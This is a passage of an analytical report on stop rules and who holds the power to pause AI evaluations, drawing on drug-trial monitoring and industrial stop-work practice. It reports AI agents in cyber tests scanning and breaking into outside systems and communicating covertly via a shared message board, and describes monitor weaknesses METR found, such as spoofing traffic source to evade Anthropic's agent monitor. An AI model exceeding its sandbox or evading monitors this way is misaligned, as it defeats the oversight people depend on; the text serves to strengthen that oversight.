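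A researcher can also benefit from a reputation for caution. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views within days, and having stopped a famous experiment might help a researcher who hopes to work for a regulator or a safety nonprofit. Coxon also still held equity in OpenAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, but his posts accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, so he probably didn't want to help one at the expense of the other.

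A tester may also stop too readily because her managers blame her for accidents but never for delays. If stopping cost Ines only $1,000 and a break-in would cost her $400,000, her threshold would be 0.25%. At a risk of 0.5%, she would halt a run that her company would rather finish, and her manager would call her overcautious. But the threshold for society is 0.2%, so she would be right to halt it. A company that complains about overcautious testers should first check whether it has counted losses to people outside the company.

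### Changing pay and promotion

Ines's employer could bring her threshold down from 50% to the company's 1% by cutting her cost of stopping from $20,000 to $400, or by raising her penalty for a break-in from $40,000 to $2 million. The larger penalty is impractical because few employees could pay it, and it would also give her a powerful reason to hide a break-in.

The simplest way to reduce the researcher's financial loss is to pay her bonus as if the launch had gone ahead on time, provided that she stopped the run in good faith. A researcher whose project is already late could abuse this by finding a reason to stop, so someone outside the project would need to check the evidence. The company could also base the payment on her average bonus in earlier years so that she never gains from a stop.

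Paying a reward for each stop would be a mistake, because it would encourage people to halt safe tests. Similarly, promoting people for the number of hazards they report would encourage testers to split one flaw into ten reports. It would be better for experienced staff to review a sample of decisions, including decisions to continue, and judge them by what the person knew at the time. Researchers would then get credit for a sensible pause that turned out to be unnecessary. This could still go wrong if the reviewers want the launch to go ahead, or if testers learn to write impressive memos instead of watching their runs.

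A company could also remove launch bonuses from testers' pay and let someone outside the product team decide their promotions. This would help with both Ines's problem and her colleague's, if it covered everyone who can stop a test. But people who lose nothing from a delay may be careless about causing one. Builders could also reward helpful testers informally, such as by recommending them for better jobs.

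The company could promise staff with a lot of unvested equity that vesting will continue for a year if it dismisses them after a good-faith stop. It could promise staff on visas that they will stay employed while an independent person reviews the dispute. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work might stop a run to gain this protection, so the reviewer would have to look at earlier performance records. The company could also cheat by waiting until the protection ends and then giving a different reason for the dismissal. Even so, the vesting promise would probably help someone in Coxon's position, two months from vesting, more than any change to bonuses.

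All these measures bring the researcher's interests closer to the company's. If Ines acted entirely in the company's interest, she would let the run continue at a risk of 0.5%, and outsiders would bear most of the expected harm. To protect them, the company would have to count their losses when it sets the threshold, but it could estimate those losses too low and leave outsiders underprotected.

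## Writing the conditions for stopping before the run starts

If a company wants its testers to act on a particular level of risk, it has to tell them what that level is, and should do so before the run starts. A stop rule is a condition, written before a run, that requires a pause or halt if a specified finding or event occurs.

When Ines noticed the scanning on Saturday, 400 copies were running and her manager wanted the score on Monday. Arguing for a stop then meant arguing against a particular launch and colleagues' bonuses. A week earlier, the same people could have discussed unexplained scanning as a hypothetical. Her manager would probably have agreed that it should pause the run, because agreeing would not yet have threatened the launch or the bonuses.

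A written rule also means that Ines only has to show that the scanning happened, rather than persuade people that it is dangerous. OpenAI delayed Astra in August 2026 because of a threshold it had published the year before, which is some evidence that companies can keep to such rules under commercial pressure.

Nobody can list every danger in advance. Few testers would have thought to write a rule about agents leaving each other messages on a shared service. So a stop rule should be a minimum, and testers should still be able to stop a run for something that isn't on the list. Even then, people may treat the list as complete and carry on because no trigger has fired. A manager who expects the rule to be binding may also insist on weak triggers. But if people argue about the triggers a week before the run, no agent is attacking anyone while they argue.

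### The parts of a stop rule

A usable stopping rule covers the event or measurement to watch, the threshold, the action to take, who is told, the time limit for a review, the conditions for restarting, and what happens to the data.

The threshold for stopping depends on how often the event happens when nothing is wrong. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft advice for companies that run drug trials, draws this distinction for side effects. A single case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, can be enough to suspect the drug. Older patients have heart attacks anyway, so someone has to compare the rates among people who take the drug and people who don't. In a hacking test, one connection to a stranger's computer should be enough to stop the run. But suspicious commands are a normal part of the test, so only an unusual number of them is a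 sign of trouble.

A stopping rule should specify whether to pause, halt or modify the run, and how widely that applies, such as to one copy of the model or all 400. It should also set a default for when nobody decides within the time limit. If the default is to resume, a dangerous run can restart because a manager was too busy to answer an email.

People often forget to decide how they will treat the data from stopped runs. If Ines pauses 30 copies and never resumes them, she could count them as failures, leave them out, or estimate how they would have finished. She should choose before she knows which result her manager would prefer, because such a choice can matter a lot, as METR's three very different figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show.

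### How drug trials do it

In many large drug trials, a data monitoring committee knows which treatment is doing better before the trial ends, but the doctors and the company do not. The committee consists of outside experts, mostly doctors, with at least one statistician, who review the interim results and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. Advisers to the US National Institutes of Health proposed such committees in 1967 because they did not expect people closely involved in a trial to be fully objective about its early results.

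The sponsor usually chooses and pays the members. The FDA advises that members should have no other financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. It also says people with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable. But it warns against defining independence so narrowly that the definition excludes the people who know most about the subject.

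The committee's members and the sponsor agree on a charter before the committee sees any results, and ideally before the first patient joins. The charter covers when the committee will meet, what data it will see and what it may recommend. The committee usually recommends continuing the trial, but it can also suggest lowering the dose, excluding patients at particular risk, or suspending the trial until it has resolved an uncertainty.

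The sponsor makes the final decision. ICH, an international body that sets standards for drug trials, gives these committees the same advisory role in its guideline. It also expects a doctor to depart from the trial's plan when necessary to remove an immediate hazard to patients. A doctor who suspends their own part in a trial without the sponsor's prior agreement must promptly explain why.

This detailed advice has little legal force. US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent. In July 2026 the FDA still listed its 2024 text as a draft, so the 2006 version remains the final one. The FDA issued its edition of the ICH guideline, *E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice* (2025), as final guidance, but such guidance is not binding.

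An AI company could copy the separation of roles fairly easily. The person who decides on a pause could see the safety alerts but not the model's score, so they would not know whether pausing would spoil a good result. The FDA would see a drawback, because it wants committees to see both a drug's benefits and its harms and weigh them against each other.

A committee would be too slow for most AI evaluations, which may finish before its members could meet. The FDA raises the same concern about short drug trials and suggests alternatives, such as a planned pause before each increase in dose. Ines could likewise launch 10 copies and read the transcripts, then launch 100 and read those transcripts before launching 400. She would still need triggers for the full run, because the smaller runs can miss rare behaviour.

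### Repeated looks and false stops

Someone who checks interim results several times has several chances to be misled. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. So a single check on a drug that does nothing has about a 5% chance of showing a significant difference.

With five equally spaced looks at the data, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to 14.2%, according to *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter citing a 1969 paper by Armitage and colleagues. With 100 looks it is 37.4%. Five independent tests would give 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. The chance is lower for five looks at one trial because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.

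Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of two treatments that each worked for 30% of patients. With 143 patients in each group, 45 had done well on one treatment and 29 on the other, a significant difference (p = 0.042). At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups were about two and a half times as large and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.212). A researcher who stopped early would have reported a difference between the treatments that did not exist.

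The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look. Pocock's method uses the same threshold every time, about 1.6% for five looks. The O'Brien-Fleming method is strictest at the beginning, when there is little data and results swing widely. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, a trial of kidney treatment in intensive care, used it for three analyses. The threshold was 0.15% after 90 deaths, 1.81% after 180 and 4.37% after 270. The last threshold is close to the ordinary 5%, so a trial that runs to the end needs only slightly stronger evidence than it would have needed without the early looks.

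These strict early thresholds apply mainly to claims that a treatment works. The FDA accepts weaker evidence for stopping a trial because of harm. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* of chloroquine and other drugs set its first boundary for harm at a z-score of 2.37 and its first boundary for benefit at 4.33. A z-score measures how far a result lies from the average expected by chance. If the drugs made no difference, a result would pass the harm boundary about once in 110 trials and the benefit boundary about once in 130,000.

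Ines has the same problem if she compares the model's rate of rule-breaking with an earlier model's every hour. Over two days she would make 48 comparisons, and without a correction she could easily stop the run because of a chance difference. She should decide in advance how many comparisons to make and use a corrected threshold. But she shouldn't require stronger evidence of danger in the first hour, because an agent can do its damage that early. She doesn't need a statistical test for an event such as a break-in.

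### What an alarm is worth

Even a good alarm gives mostly false warnings if dangerous runs are rare. In this invented example, 1% of a company's 1,000 runs are dangerous. The alarm fires on 90% of the dangerous runs and 5% of the safe ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe runs | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Share that is dangerous | 15.4% | 0.1% | 1% |

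There are 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so about 15% are true. A responder who investigates dozens of alarms may start to assume the next one is false.

That would be an expensive habit. With the costs given earlier, Ines's company gained by halting whenever the risk of a break-in exceeded 1%. If every dangerous run leads to a break-in, an alarm raises that risk from 1% to 15%.

Instead of halting at every alarm, the company could pause the run and ask someone to investigate. The table below uses the earlier costs of $20,000 for a one-day pause, $200,000 for a halt and $20 million for a break-in. It leaves out the one dangerous run that sets off no alarm, because that run would add the same cost to every row.

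| Response to each alarm | Dangerous runs that continue | Safe runs halted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 9 | 0 | $180 million |
| Halt | 0 | 49.5 | $11.7 million |
| Pause; reviewers miss 10% of dangerous runs and halt 5% of safe ones | 0.9 | 2.5 | $21.3 million |
| Pause; reviewers miss 2% of dangerous runs and halt 30% of safe ones | 0.18 | 14.9 | $9.5 million |

The reviewers in the third row let nearly one dangerous run continue, which costs the company more than all the safe runs they save, even though 77% of the runs they halt are dangerous. The reviewers in the last row halt many more safe runs, but they still cost the company less than an automatic halt would.

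A short pause is better than a halt if it contains the danger as fully and the reviewers resume a run only after finding a harmless explanation. If they resume whenever they fail to prove danger, the company may do better with automatic halts. A halt is also better when nobody competent is available to review the run, or when an agent has already entered an outsider's system and no explanation would justify letting it continue.

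Drug trials also leave room for judgement. Ciolino and colleagues recommend that committees generally treat statistical boundaries as guides, because a boundary doesn't reflect the rest of the evidence. An AI company could make the pause compulsory, since pausing causes little disruption, and let people decide whether to halt or restart the run.

### A stop rule for a cyber evaluation

Ines could fit the rule below on one page. Its numbers are invented, and a company would need to test its own alarm before setting real ones.

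| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every copy of the model in this evaluation, until the tester on duty confirms that all of them have ended |
| Halt all copies | An agent gains access to any system outside the approved list |
| Pause all copies | An agent tries to reach such a system; copies communicate in a way the test does not allow; monitoring fails for 10 minutes; or the alarm fires on more than 40 of the 400 copies |
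| Pause one copy | The alarm fires on that copy |
| Modify | Remove any task whose target is offline or that has no solution, and record the change beside the score |
| Unlisted dangers | The tester on duty may pause the run and write down the reason afterwards |
| Who is told | The tester and the security engineer on call, at once; the decision owner, within an hour; the owner of any outside system involved, as soon as the company can identify them |
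| Review | Two people, one from another team, decide within 4 hours for one copy and 24 hours for all copies; if they do not, the pause becomes a halt |
| Restart | The reviewers write down the cause, the repair and any similar events that other teams have seen; the decision owner signs; the first new run has 10 copies |
| Data | Keep all logs; report the score both with and without the copies that the rule stopped |
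| Changes | Stricter triggers may take effect at any time; looser ones wait for the next evaluation |

The scanning that Ines saw on Saturday would pause all 400 copies, because an agent was trying to reach systems outside the test. The limit of 40 alarms is based on the example above. An alarm like that one would fire on about 23 of 400 copies even if nothing unusual was happening, so a limit of 20 would stop most runs for no reason.

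The trigger for communication between copies would have required OpenAI's responders to pause on 27 June. It is easy to write with hindsight, though, and the next incident may involve something not in the table. The line on unlisted dangers covers that case only if the tester on duty recognises the danger and is willing to act.

The 24-hour limit may be too short for a complicated incident. Reviewers who want the score may then accept the first harmless explanation they find rather than let the run end. A company could allow one extension if all copies stay paused.

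### Conditions that concern the model itself

Every trigger in the table protects people or the quality of the result. A company that takes seriously the possibility that a model has experiences might add others. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas advise organisations whose work might create conscious AI to move gradually towards systems that are more likely to be conscious, under strict safety protocols, and to consider outside advice on whether to go further.

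These are principles for a research programme, so a tester would have to turn them into conditions for a single run. For example, the tester might plan to pause if the model repeatedly asks for a task to end, or produces signs of distress in more than a set share of transcripts. A model's words are weak evidence of what it feels, if it feels anything, because it learned to write from people and its developer can train it to say almost anything about itself. Halting a test that protects the public would be hard to defend on that evidence alone. Shortening the task or removing an unnecessarily unpleasant part disrupts the test much less, and may be reasonable even to someone who thinks the chance of harm is small.

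### How stop rules fail

Vague triggers are probably the easiest mistake to make. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as METR quotes it, a model reaches the "High" level for biological risk if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". Two careful people could disagree about what is meaningful. Microsoft argues that thresholds written in words are more flexible than numerical ones while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. Such thresholds are reasonable for a release decision, which senior staff can discuss for weeks, but much less useful to a responder who has 30 minutes to judge an alert.

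Numerical limits are harder to reinterpret, but someone can change them. Suppose the alarm has fired on 38 of Ines's copies by Saturday evening, and her manager raises the limit from 40 to 60 because the alarm seems oversensitive. The manager may be right about the alarm, but nobody can tell whether the manager would have called it oversensitive if the count had been 12.

The FDA similarly does not want a committee to redesign a drug trial after seeing which treatment is ahead, because suspicion that the results influenced the change can severely damage the trial's credibility. If information from outside the trial calls for a change, the sponsor or a steering committee should propose it, since they have not seen the results. When patients face an imminent hazard, however, the FDA wants the sponsor to make any necessary changes as quickly as possible. Ines's rule follows the same reasoning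 by letting people tighten a trigger during the run but not loosen it.

A company can also follow its rule for stopping and then restart, as OpenAI did on 7 July, without fully understanding what went wrong. By contrast, if a drug trial goes outside a range that the sponsor set in advance, ICH expects the sponsor to find out whether there is a systemic problem.

SLAC's *Stop Work Procedure* (2025) sets a stricter test for restarting work at a US physics laboratory. After a stop for imminent danger, the supervisor has to update the safety controls to reflect the investigation's findings. Three other people have to accept the new controls before a more senior director can authorise a restart. Anyone involved who thinks the restart is unjustified can appeal.

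If an investigation finds no cause for the stop, the best compromise is usually a small run with closer monitoring. An indefinite pause would leave the company without a result, and a full restart would repeat the conditions that led to the stop. The decision owner should record that the cause is still unknown, so that nobody takes the restart as a finding that the original run was safe.

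## Choosing who holds the power to stop

Someone has to apply a stop rule and deal with unforeseen dangers that it doesn't cover. A company could give that power to any researcher working on the experiment, to a safety officer or committee separate from the people building the model, to its chief executive and board, or to someone outside the company. These people see different evidence and have different things to lose, so it may make sense for one to start a pause and another to decide when it ends.

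### Any researcher on the run

SLAC, the US physics laboratory with the strict test for restarting work, lets everyone who works on its site, including subcontractors, stop a job that threatens imminent danger. An AI company could learn most from the order of the first three steps in SLAC's 22-step procedure. First, someone who sees a danger warns the people at risk and asks whoever is doing the work to stop. The worker must then stop, even if the hazard is only perceived. After that, the two of them discuss whether the danger is real.

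If the workers agree that the danger isn't imminent, they check whether the job is still within its approved scope and whether it involves a new hazard, and they call the supervisor if they are unsure. If the danger is imminent, the supervisor reports it to the laboratory and finds out how far the problem extends. The building's manager makes the equipment safe, and an associate director tells the laboratory's director and the local office of the US Department of Energy. One worker can stop the work, but nobody may restart it until five people have signed a form.

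On 27 June, OpenAI's responders considered whether the agents' behaviour was a problem while the agents kept running. In SLAC's sequence, the pause would have come before the discussion.

However, SLAC's rule as written would not have covered their case, because it is mainly about death and serious physical harm and leaves lesser problems to ordinary supervision. An AI company would need its own definition of imminent danger, which might include an agent reaching a system it has no permission to use. It should also keep its records for longer than the 90 days SLAC requires. If OpenAI had completed a form on 26 May, when its agents already had internet access, that schedule would have let it throw the form away on 24 August, two days before it published its report.

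US rules for offshore oil and gas, which regulators tightened after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, give similar authority to everyone on a rig. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. One designated person decides when the danger has passed and records the decision to resume in writing. This is much faster than collecting the five signatures SLAC requires, and speed matters on a rig because a half-finished job can itself be dangerous. But that one person may badly want the work done. An AI evaluation is usually safe to leave paused, so SLAC's slower restart suits it better.

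Toyota's version is the simplest. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that anyone on a Toyota production line who suspects a threat to safety or quality can pull a cord that stops production while someone deals with the problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that nobody may punish a worker for pulling it. The rule also removes any doubt about who may stop the work, which was Ines's problem.

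People do not always use a power they have, as the survey of Californian anaesthetists showed. Several US government agencies have formal channels for employees who disagree with a policy. Most of these agencies prohibit retaliation, but Hastings-Woodhouse reports that fear of it has often deterred people from using the channels.

After several fatal accidents in the 1970s, airlines began training junior crew members to speak up. An AI company could similarly have every new tester pause a harmless run in their first week. It would be harder to tell whether the training worked, because frequent pauses may be a sign of watchful testers or of badly designed tests, and testers may go a year without pausing either because the tests are safe or because they are afraid to stop one.

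Companies will worry more about unnecessary pauses and sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this problem for a hypothetical US government project to build very advanced AI. She proposes letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately by telling a designated colleague to stop it. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. She also considers letting staff only request a pause, which would make sabotage harder but could be too slow if a danger develops within minutes.

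Short pauses cost so little that a company can tolerate many mistaken ones. In the earlier example, a one-day pause cost Ines's company $20,000, so an hour costs about $830. If 100 researchers each paused a run for an hour every month for no good reason, the company would lose about $83,000 a month, or about $1 million a year. It would break even if the power to pause runs prevented one $20 million break-in every 20 years. Interrupting a large training run would cost far more, and a saboteur could pause the same run every hour. So anyone who wants to pause a run again after a reviewer has cleared it should have to show new evidence.

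### A safety officer or committee

A safety officer who does not build models can compare one team's alert with alerts from the rest of a company. OpenAI's leaders lacked this information when they restarted ExploitGym on 7 July. A company can also pay such an officer a salary that doesn't depend on a model's launch.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have something like this, but they designed it for decisions about releasing or training a model. Those decisions take weeks, so it may not help much with a test that goes wrong over a weekend. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received 90% as an advisory committee, the highest score of any company, but only 50% for its ability to challenge management, because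 OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without its participation.

Anthropic's equivalent has more formal power. An earlier version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving relevant decisions about training and deployment. Under that version, the officer and the chief executive reached their conclusions together, then shared them with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to help choose its directors and protect its public mission. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions alongside management or challenge management's decisions. One person would find it hard to do both, because an officer who has helped approve a test has a reason to defend it later.

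Google DeepMind has published less about who does what. Its framework mentions a governance review without identifying who carries it out, and a researcher there could not learn from the framework who can stop a run. Stelling and colleagues gave the company 12% for risk governance, compared with 35% for OpenAI and 49% for Anthropic. These scores measure what companies had promised in writing by 2025, so Google DeepMind may have a capable committee that it has not described.

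NASA's standard for software whose failure could kill astronauts is a useful guide to how separate a safety officer should be from the builders. As Rosenbacke and colleagues describe it, a separate team checks the software (technical independence), under separate managers (managerial independence) and with a separate budget (financial independence). They argue that one of these alone is not enough. A separate team can't do much if its manager also runs the launch and tells it to hurry. Even a team with its own manager is vulnerable if somebody else controls its resources, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found when it asked for more computing power.

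By this standard, the Safety Advisory Group lacks managerial independence because its members are company leaders. Any officer on the company's payroll also lacks full financial independence. A company could get closer to the standard if its board set the officer's pay and budget, and if only the board could dismiss the officer. The officer would still depend on the company but not on the team that wants the launch, and independence from that team matters more for a decision about a single test.

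The officer has the same main weakness as Tomas, the security engineer, in that he doesn't know the test. This matters less if Ines can pause the run herself and then explain it to him, because nothing gets worse while the run is paused. A company would also need at least five full-time officers to keep one on duty for all 168 hours of the week. A small company may have to share officers with other companies or limit its riskiest tests to working hours.

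### The chief executive and the board

The largest stops of 2026, such as the delay to Astra, all needed senior leaders. Leaders may also be the first to hear about some dangers. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of a diplomatic crisis that technical staff would know nothing about, in which one country is alarmed by another's progress in AI.

But the same leaders are responsible for revenue and the launch, and they don't usually read the transcripts. A board can correct a chief executive's bias, if it is willing to. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information, review decisions and reverse them. This is unusual. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the 12 companies had almost nothing in their frameworks about a board-level risk committee. Anthropic scored low, and only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver had detailed arrangements.

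A board can decide what has to happen before certain kinds of run begin, even if it can't supervise a run that lasts a weekend. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the technical team has to convince the board at several checkpoints, such as before training, before staff start using the model internally and before it gets access to more systems. The team presents a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe, and a supermajority of the board must approve it. If the team can't make the case, the work stops without anyone having to prove that it is dangerous.

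A checkpoint like this would have been useful before OpenAI restarted ExploitGym on 7 July. But nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A company with competitors will probably find that conclusion harder to accept than her imaginary government project.

Competition can change what leaders promise, as when Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. The change log for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) records that the company replaced the whole policy on 24 February with a version built around published safety goals and risk reports. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April the company clarified that it was still free to pause development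 whenever it thought this appropriate. METR's December 2025 count of eight companies with conditions for halting development included Anthropic's old policy, so the count is now out of date.

Freedom to pause helps a worried employee much less than a duty to pause, because without a duty she has to persuade leaders who may have strong reasons to continue.

A company could drop its commitment to pause development and still keep a strict duty to pause unsafe tests. Anthropic's position on pausing development is reasonable on one point, which is that a company that stops alone could lose years of work and its place among the leading developers while, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, the world is no safer. But this is a poor argument against pausing one evaluation, because no competitor gets years ahead while Ines spends a day checking why her agents are scanning the internet.

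Leaders can also rewrite the rules that bind them. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished some evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. This is plausible, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting a lapse that nobody outside would have noticed. But after the change, an employee could no longer use the three-month deadline to argue for a test.

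In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers. These powers could make the reviews more honest, but they do not let the trust stop an experiment.

### An outsider

Outside evaluators do not lose a bonus when a model's launch is late. Until 2026, they mostly tested models remotely, so they learned little about how a company supervised its own agents. In an embedded assessment, they have employee-like access to the company's systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices.

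METR carried out the first such assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, this revealed several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about. For example, changing a single setting made an agent's traffic appear to come from a different source, so the monitor ignored it. Another bug had left some agents' helpers unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours of METR finding it. The second assessment took place after the damage, when METR spent six days at OpenAI with Redwood that summer.

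The pilot at Anthropic is good evidence that outsiders can find dangers a company has missed. It is weaker evidence that outsiders can get those dangers fixed, because Anthropic chose to cooperate. METR's public report describes no procedure for handling a refusal.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside team permanently, with desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk staff. He proposed letting the company remove sensitive details from the team's reports, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Sam Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support.

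The promise about unfavourable findings would be a real change, because in 2025 none of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had committed to letting outside evaluators report without interference. But so far it is only a chief executive's promise, and a contract still has to set out what the evaluators may see, who can end their access and what happens when they disagree with the company.

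Charnock and colleagues, mostly from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, propose three steps for escalating such disagreements. Evaluators would first take a serious finding to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. If that person did not resolve it, they would take it to the board or another oversight body. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety, they would go to a government body. Charnock and colleagues do not specify which findings should trigger each step, and they accept that companies may be reluctant to agree to the last one while the assessments are voluntary.

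At every step of the ladder, the evaluator is asking someone else to act. The ladder makes it harder for a company to ignore a warning, but it does not give the evaluator the authority to stop an experiment. The September commitments do not appear to give evaluators that authority either. In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote that they had found no company that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

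One proposal is a contract under which companies would pay into a common fund for an independent supervisor inside each company. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive and could block a short, published list of actions, including releasing a model above a stated level of ability and letting agents operate outside a sandbox. In an emergency, the supervisor could impose a brief stop, which only an independent body could extend, and the company would have a right to a fast appeal.

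Even this supervisor might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI approved the July runs as tests inside a sandbox, and starting such a test is not on the proposed list. A company could add large cyber evaluations to the list, but then the supervisor would have to review many safe tests to catch a few dangerous ones.

A regulator can also leave its powers unused. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023. An outside AI supervisor would have similar reasons to hesitate, since wrongly stopping an experiment would be expensive and draw attention, unlike sending a warning letter.

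US meat inspection avoids this problem. Charnock and colleagues note that a plant cannot slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present. An AI company could agree to run its most dangerous tests only while an outside evaluator is watching. The evaluator could then stop a test by leaving the room, without having to persuade the chief executive. There are far too few qualified evaluators to do this for every test, but it might be feasible for the largest hacking runs.

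The table below applies NASA's standard to some of these people. The judgements are rough, and the details would depend on the company.

| Holder | Technical independence | Managerial independence | Financial independence | Power over a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher on the run | No | No | No | Can pause it if the company allows this |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Partly | No | No | Can only recommend |
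| A board's safety committee | Partly; relies on reports from staff | Yes | No | Can reverse a decision, usually later |
| METR as embedded evaluator | Partly; relies on the company for access | Yes | Yes | None |

The most independent people in the table have the least power over a run while it is happening. The researcher can act within seconds but depends entirely on the company. It would be a mistake to give all the power to either the researcher or the most independent people, or to wait for someone who is both fully independent and always present.

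### Splitting the power

A company could divide the power to stop an experiment into three parts. Anyone working on a run could pause it. Someone outside the team that built the model would review the pause within a few hours and decide whether it should stand. Nobody who built the model could discard the results.

Hastings-Woodhouse makes a similar proposal, in which any staff member can call an immediate halt and more senior people review it later. Staff would have to justify the pause to the project's compliance and risk teams within the hour and take a credible threat to the board a few hours later. She also suggests keeping the colleague who carries out the pause away from the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. This makes sense for a very persuasive model, though someone who has never used the model may find it harder to understand what has gone wrong.

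Each half of the split design supports the other. Ines's colleague, for example, could have saved his bonus by halting a test that was going badly. He gains much less by stopping if he can't discard the early results. A company that protects results this way takes less risk in letting more people pause tests.

When a result really is invalid, the builder could explain why in writing, and the reviewer could then exclude it from the main score but keep the original figure in the report. Partial results also need a clear label, because a score from the first 20 tasks can be very misleading. Company lawyers may object to keeping so much, since a company can be compelled to disclose internal records once it shares them with evaluators, as Charnock and colleagues warn. That risk is real, but a company will look much worse if anyone finds out that it destroyed evidence of a dangerous test.

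The hardest detail to settle is whether a run should stay paused if the reviewer does not answer. Hastings-Woodhouse requires senior approval for a pause of more than an hour, partly to limit sabotage. Suppose Ines pauses her run on Saturday morning and nobody senior replies until Monday. Staying paused for two days costs the company $40,000, while restarting risks a $20 million break-in. Even if the company counts only its own losses, the run should restart automatically only if the chance of a break-in is below 0.2%, and nobody can be that confident about a run that a tester has just paused for unexplained scanning. So a pause should continue until someone reviews it, and the company should address sabotage by looking at who keeps pausing runs and why.

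Under this design, the OpenAI team that saw an agent using the message board in late May could have paused the runs without first finding out who was in charge, provided it thought the matter serious enough. On 27 June, the design would probably have failed. The on-call staff had no obvious stake in the score but still advised that the run could continue, and an independent reviewer might have agreed with them. The design would have helped only if somebody else on the run had been worried enough to pause it anyway, and if the on-call staff had not been allowed to cancel that pause by themselves. A company therefore also needs stop rules that require a pause whatever the people on duty think.

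The restart on 7 July is a more promising case. A reviewer who had to approve every restart and could read every team's incident records would have had a good chance of connecting the compromised service with the message board that other staff had seen in May and June, if those staff had recorded it.

The design would not have helped between 8 and 12 July, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to pause. But on 19 July it would have let the first person to read the alert pause the runs at once and investigate afterwards, saving several hours.

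The reviewer could become too friendly with the builders, or learn that approving restarts is the easiest way to avoid conflict. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating outside evaluators for this reason, and a company could do the same with its internal reviewers. An embedded evaluator could also check a random sample of the reviewers' decisions each month. This would be a good use of outsiders who cannot be present for every run, and they would not need any power that companies have so far been unwilling to give.

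### What a real answer contains

Many companies could claim to have a design like this already. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for such claims. To pass, a company must name a person who owns the decision to stop an AI system, rather than a committee or a job title. It must give the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so, and a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a stop that somebody has used, or has tested in front of an independent observer, or admit that neither has happened.

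Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they may benefit if companies adopt their ideas. The test is still useful because it is hard to pass with vague language. OpenAI's account of its August plan gives numbers, such as time limits for responders, and the company has stopped runs, but it has not named the person who decides on a restart. Anthropic's account of its pause gives a date, 23 July, and the pause was a real stop, but the account does not name the person who ordered it.

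A named decision-maker who is blamed for every accident may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps a good record by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge the decision-maker by the evidence available at the time and keep the names of people who objected out of the public summary.

The reported time should run until the last copy has stopped, but a company could easily report only how long it takes to send the stop command. In July, stopping every copy took OpenAI more than a week. A drill would reveal such delays before an emergency.

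The US government's system for sending urgent intelligence warnings to the president shows how much a measured target can help. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a declassified CIA report which found that warnings took nine and a half hours on average before the system existed and less than an hour in its first year. The State Department still runs exercises in which staff try to deliver a message in under ten minutes.

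Ines's company could give a good answer in a short paragraph. It would name the head of evaluation safety as the person who has been responsible for every restart since 1 March. It would report that staff paused 14 runs in the last quarter, that reviewers took a median of two hours to respond, and that five of the pauses led to a change in the test. It would also say that in the latest drill, with an outside evaluator watching, a junior tester stopped 397 of 400 copies in six minutes, and that nobody could find the other three until the next day.

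## Raising an objection inside the company

Suppose Ines pauses her run on Saturday, and on Sunday morning the reviewer decides that the scanning was harmless and restarts it. Ines disagrees, but she no longer has any power over the experiment, so she has to persuade someone who does.

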